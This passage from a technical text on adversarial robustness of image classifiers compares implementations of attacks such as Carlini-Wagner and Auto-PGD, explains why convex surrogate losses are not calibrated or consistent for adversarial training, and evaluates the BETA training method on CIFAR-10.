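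Scores can differ more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. On one adversarially trained network, the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2 in one library and 44.8 in Torchattacks, which skips the search over c. One implementation of the L∞ version scored 94.9 on one network and 0.6 on another. Auto-PGD for L1 scored 90.9 in its original code but about 26 in a library that defaults to five random starts instead of one, because the extra starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

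The gap between the scores of two Auto-PGD implementations on ImageNet is hard to explain. The original code scored 36.2 in L2 and 39.1 in L∞, while another library's version scored 95.9 and 97. The original used the cross-entropy and the other version used the DLR, but some other difference in the code probably accounts for much of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the original code, again with cross-entropy, was slightly ahead of the other version in L2. And when Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network in L∞, Auto-PGD left 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with the untargeted DLR.

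Some published scores do not fit the definition. The Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image on CIFAR-10 and no backward pass, so it cannot have searched for a perturbation and should have scored 0. Instead, its L∞ scores on the five networks average 61, almost the same as the Carlini-Wagner attack's 62.5. The cause is unclear, but low scores in general deserve little weight, especially for attacks that often failed. The fault in the attack itself seems to depend on processing images in batches, because the same code scored 98.5, among the best results, when it processed one image at a time.

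The score also depends on the hardest image. Suppose again that the best distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. An attack that doubles all three scores 46%. If the third image's best distance is 10 instead, ε₀ rises to 10 and an attack that doubles every distance scores 96%. A few very robust images can therefore push all scores towards 100%, and two attacks whose scores differ by one point may find quite different distances for a typical image.

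A score near 100% also doesn't mean that an attack found the true minimum, because the reference distances are only upper bounds. All 102 implementations use gradients, so the reference distances would be too large for a network whose gradients are misleading for most of them. No attack scored 100% overall, so even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that others found. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks, as AutoAttack does for a fixed perturbation budget.

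## Why a loss that works for search can fail in training

The searches described so far keep the classifier fixed and change the input. In adversarial training, a surrogate loss also helps choose the classifier. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the defender looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. A loss that works well for the attacker can lead the defender to the wrong classifier.

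### What the defender wants to minimise

Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier then needs only one score s(x), the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1. The margin m is s(x) for an input labelled +1 and −s(x) for an input labelled −1. The adversarial 0-1 loss of an input is 1 if some perturbation within the budget ε brings the margin to zero or below, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the data is the adversarial error, the share of inputs misclassified under a perfect attack.

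Because this loss is a step function, the defender trains on a surrogate φ(m) that falls as the margin rises. Two common choices are the training hinge, max(1 − m, 0), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), which is the two-class cross-entropy. (The attack losses in earlier sections rise with the margin because the attacker wants the margin to be low.)

A surrogate is consistent if driving its average to its minimum always drives the adversarial error to its minimum too. Calibration is a similar requirement at a single input, where the label is +1 with some probability η. It is easier to check but does not always imply consistency. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) note in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that work on ordinary classification often uses "calibration" for what they call consistency.

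### Inputs with uncertain labels

For ordinary classification error, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The hinge and the logistic loss both qualify. For adversarial error, however, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) found in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers.

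If the weight vector has length 1, an input's L2 distance from the decision boundary equals the size of its score. The adversarial 0-1 loss is therefore 1 whenever m ≤ ε. Suppose an input's label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If its score is within ε of zero, the attacker can cause an error whichever label occurs, so the expected loss is 1. If the score is further from zero, the classifier is wrong for one label and right for the other even under attack, so the expected loss is 1/2. The defender should therefore move the boundary away from this input, in either direction.

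A convex loss does not reward that. By convexity,

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(0)

so a score of zero, right on the boundary, is always among the best. In ordinary classification this does no harm, because the expected error at such an input is 1/2 whatever the score. With a budget of 0.5, the expected losses at three scores are:

| Loss | s = 0 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
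| Training hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.771 |
| Ramp, no shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ramp, shifted by 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The hinge loss is the same for all three scores, and the logistic loss is lowest for the worst one. Only the shifted ramp, explained below, is lowest for the score that is safe from attack.

The same failure can occur when the labels are not perfectly balanced. If the label is +1 with probability 0.6, the logistic loss is lowest at a score of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That is still within 0.5 of the boundary, so the adversarial loss is 1 when it could be 0.4.

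The theorem also applies to adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs before computing the loss. For these linear classifiers, the worst perturbation lowers the margin m by ε, so the worst-case loss is φ(m − ε), which is still a convex function of the margin.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extend the result to the worst-case loss that adversarial training uses,

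max φ(m(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where φ is convex and never increases with the margin. They prove that this loss is not calibrated for any set of classifiers that meets two conditions. The set must contain the classifier that scores every input as zero. For each input, it must also contain one classifier that is positive throughout the surrounding ball of radius ε and one that is negative throughout it.

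For an input with evenly balanced labels, as before, the all-zero classifier has a worst-case loss of φ(0) for either label. No other classifier does better on average, because any classifier's worst-case loss is at least its loss at the unperturbed input, which averages φ(0) or more across the two labels. The all-zero classifier therefore minimises the surrogate. But a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, so this classifier's adversarial loss is 1, while a classifier that is positive throughout the ball has an adversarial loss of 1/2.

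The theorem covers networks with one layer of rectified linear units. It also applies to deeper networks whose final layer has an adjustable constant, since they can output any fixed value, including zero, for every input.

The failure can occur even when ties are not counted as errors. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes an example in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The classifier outputs 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it outputs −1/n. The attacker can move any input labelled +1 to the centre, and inputs labelled −1 are already misclassified almost everywhere, so the adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 50%. Yet as n grows, the first classifier's worst-case convex loss approaches the lowest value any classifier can reach.

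### The shifted ramp loss

A calibrated loss has to penalise scores near zero more than scores of either sign further out, which a convex loss cannot do. Bao and colleagues turn to bounded losses such as the shifted ramp:

φ(m) = min(1, max(0, (1 − m + β)/2))

It equals 1 for margins up to β − 1, then falls in a straight line to 0 at β + 1. For bounded, continuous losses that never increase with the margin, and that meet a further condition on their shape, the loss is calibrated for linear classifiers exactly when

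φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(s) + φ(−s) for every s between ε and 1

With no shift, the two sides of the inequality are equal, because any decrease in the ramp loss for one label is matched by an equal increase for the other. A shift β between 1 − ε and 1 + ε makes the inequality strict. The sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(m − β)) works with any positive shift.

With β = 1, the ramp loss is flat for every misclassified input, so those inputs contribute no gradient to training. Attackers had the same problem with losses on probabilities. Calibration concerns the minimum of the loss and does not ensure that training can reach it.

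Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the MNIST digit 0 from each of the other digits, with a budget of 0.1 and a shift β of 0.5. Averaged over the nine pairs, the adversarial error was 10.3% with the ramp loss, 11.4% with the hinge, 13.0% with the sigmoid and 28.6% with the logistic. They conclude that the non-convex losses did better, but the convex hinge beat the non-convex sigmoid on average. The ramp loss was also not calibrated under their corrected condition, which requires a shift of at least 0.9 for this budget. The experiment shows that the choice of loss matters, but it provides little evidence about calibration.

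### Calibration without consistency

The first version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration was sufficient for consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrected version. Without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers, and neither is the worst-case version of any such loss. This rules out both the shifted ramp and the convex losses.

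A loss that has the right minimum at every input can still fail in training, because a linear classifier cannot choose its score at each input separately. The compromise between inputs that minimises the loss can differ from the one that minimises adversarial error. Awasthi and colleagues placed inputs evenly on a circle and gave a quarter of the inputs in one quadrant the opposite label. The best linear classifier had a direction of 45 degrees and an adversarial error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp or logistic loss gave a direction of about 8 degrees, which was far from the best direction but raised the error only slightly, to about 52.6%.

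Some calibrated losses are provably consistent when two conditions hold. The set of classifiers must contain one with zero adversarial error and one that achieves the lowest surrogate loss possible for any function. A test on two separable line segments shows that the first condition alone is not enough. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the adversarial error was 7.0% for the hinge loss and 7.8% for a calibrated ramp loss. A much steeper ramp, which a linear classifier could reduce to zero on these data, gave no errors.

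### When convex losses work after all

Convex losses fail because of inputs where both labels are about equally likely, so they may work if there are no such inputs. Massart's noise condition requires the more likely label's probability to exceed one half by at least a fixed amount at every input. Under this condition, Bao and colleagues prove that the hinge loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. The logistic loss is also calibrated if the more likely label's probability is above a threshold that depends on the budget, such as 52.5% for a budget of 0.1 and 62.2% for a budget of 0.5.

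Even with clean labels, a convex loss can be inconsistent, because an attacker can create ambiguity. Suppose every input at 0 is labelled −1, every input at 1 is labelled +1, the two are equally common, and the perturbation budget is 0.6. The attacker can move both groups to 0.5, where the labels are evenly balanced. A classifier that outputs −0.001 below 0.5 and +0.001 above it has almost the lowest possible convex loss under attack and is right on every unperturbed input, but its adversarial error is 100%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always answers +1.

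Frank's analysis therefore looks at the data after the best possible attack. It allows any classifier, not just linear ones or networks of a certain size. In this setting, a loss is consistent for all data exactly when some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0)

Frank and Niles-Weed proved this result. The shifted ramp meets the condition, but no convex loss does. A convex loss that is consistent for ordinary error is still consistent for adversarial error if the data has a probability density and, under some optimal attack, inputs whose two labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

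If the inputs in two classes follow bell curves with means −0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the best attack with budget ε shifts each curve by ε towards the other. For any budget below 0.5, the classes are equally likely only at the midpoint between the curves, which has probability zero, so convex losses are consistent. At a budget of 0.5, the curves coincide, every input is equally likely to belong to either class, and consistency fails.

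Frank also bounds how much adversarial error can remain when the surrogate is close to its minimum. If the likelier label has a probability of at least 75% everywhere after an optimal attack, then with the hinge, the excess adversarial error is at most about 5.2 times the excess worst-case loss. The factor grows without limit as this threshold approaches 50%.

The simplest bound needs no assumption about noise. Whenever an attack can succeed, the worst-case loss is at least φ(0), so

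adversarial error ≤ average worst-case loss / φ(0)

For the logistic loss, φ(0) is about 0.693, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees an adversarial error of at most about 10%. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier has zero adversarial error, and driving the convex loss to zero finds one. The negative theorems are therefore a weak argument against convex losses when the classes are well separated, and matter most when the classes overlap or lie close together relative to the budget.

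### Attacking a fixed model is a different problem

None of these theorems counts against a convex loss as a tool for attack. They concern a defender who must choose one score for an input that may carry either label. An attacker faces a fixed classifier and a known label, so there is nothing to average. With two classes, every strictly decreasing φ even has the same best perturbation, because

max φ(m(x + δ)) = φ(min m(x + δ))

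with both sides taken over the perturbations within the budget. The shape of φ affects the slopes that gradient descent follows, and the balance with a distance penalty, but not which perturbation within the budget is best.

With three or more classes, the untargeted cross-entropy depends on more than the margin, which is why an attack using it could miss an error in the earlier three-class example. This failure is a fault in the attack and is unrelated to calibration.

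### BETA: attack with the margin, train with cross-entropy

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the defender different losses. Each training update runs BETA, their margin attack on each wrong class, and then lowers the defender's cross-entropy at the perturbed input.

Standard adversarial training, where both players use the cross-entropy, lowers an upper bound on the adversarial error, provided that the attack finds the maximum loss. If any perturbation within the budget causes an error, the cross-entropy there is at least 0.693, so the maximum over the budget is too. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy attack returned a correctly classified input, but its loss of 0.97 was still above 0.693. "Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" therefore goes too far when it argues that standard training gives no guarantee of robustness. In theory, BETA's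 advantage is a tighter bound, because the cross-entropy at its perturbation is also at least 0.693 whenever an error exists and is never above the maximum.

BETA does not solve the calibration problem either. With two classes, the perturbation that minimises the margin also maximises the cross-entropy. BETA and standard training therefore minimise the same worst-case convex loss, and the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues applies to both.

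Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in L∞ with a budget of 8/255. They tested both the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and the final checkpoint. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of their five attacks produced. TRADES and MART are two variants of adversarial training.

| Training attack | Unperturbed accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Attack gradients per image |
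|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 10 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 10 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% | 10 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% | 45 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 90 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 180 |

At the best checkpoint, ten steps of BETA gained less than one point over PGD and required nine times as many attack gradients. BETA also gave higher accuracy on unperturbed images. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, each step would need 999 gradients, which makes the method impractical without a way to select a few likely classes.

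The networks differ more clearly in robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. The network trained with PGD lost about four points between its best and last checkpoints, while the networks trained with BETA lost less than half a point. Robey and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's loss. But BETA also used far more gradients and attacked every wrong class separately, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the loss. Training against a targeted cross-entropy attack on each wrong class, with the same number of steps as BETA, would separate the two explanations. A defender can avoid most of the drop with little extra work by keeping the best checkpoint.
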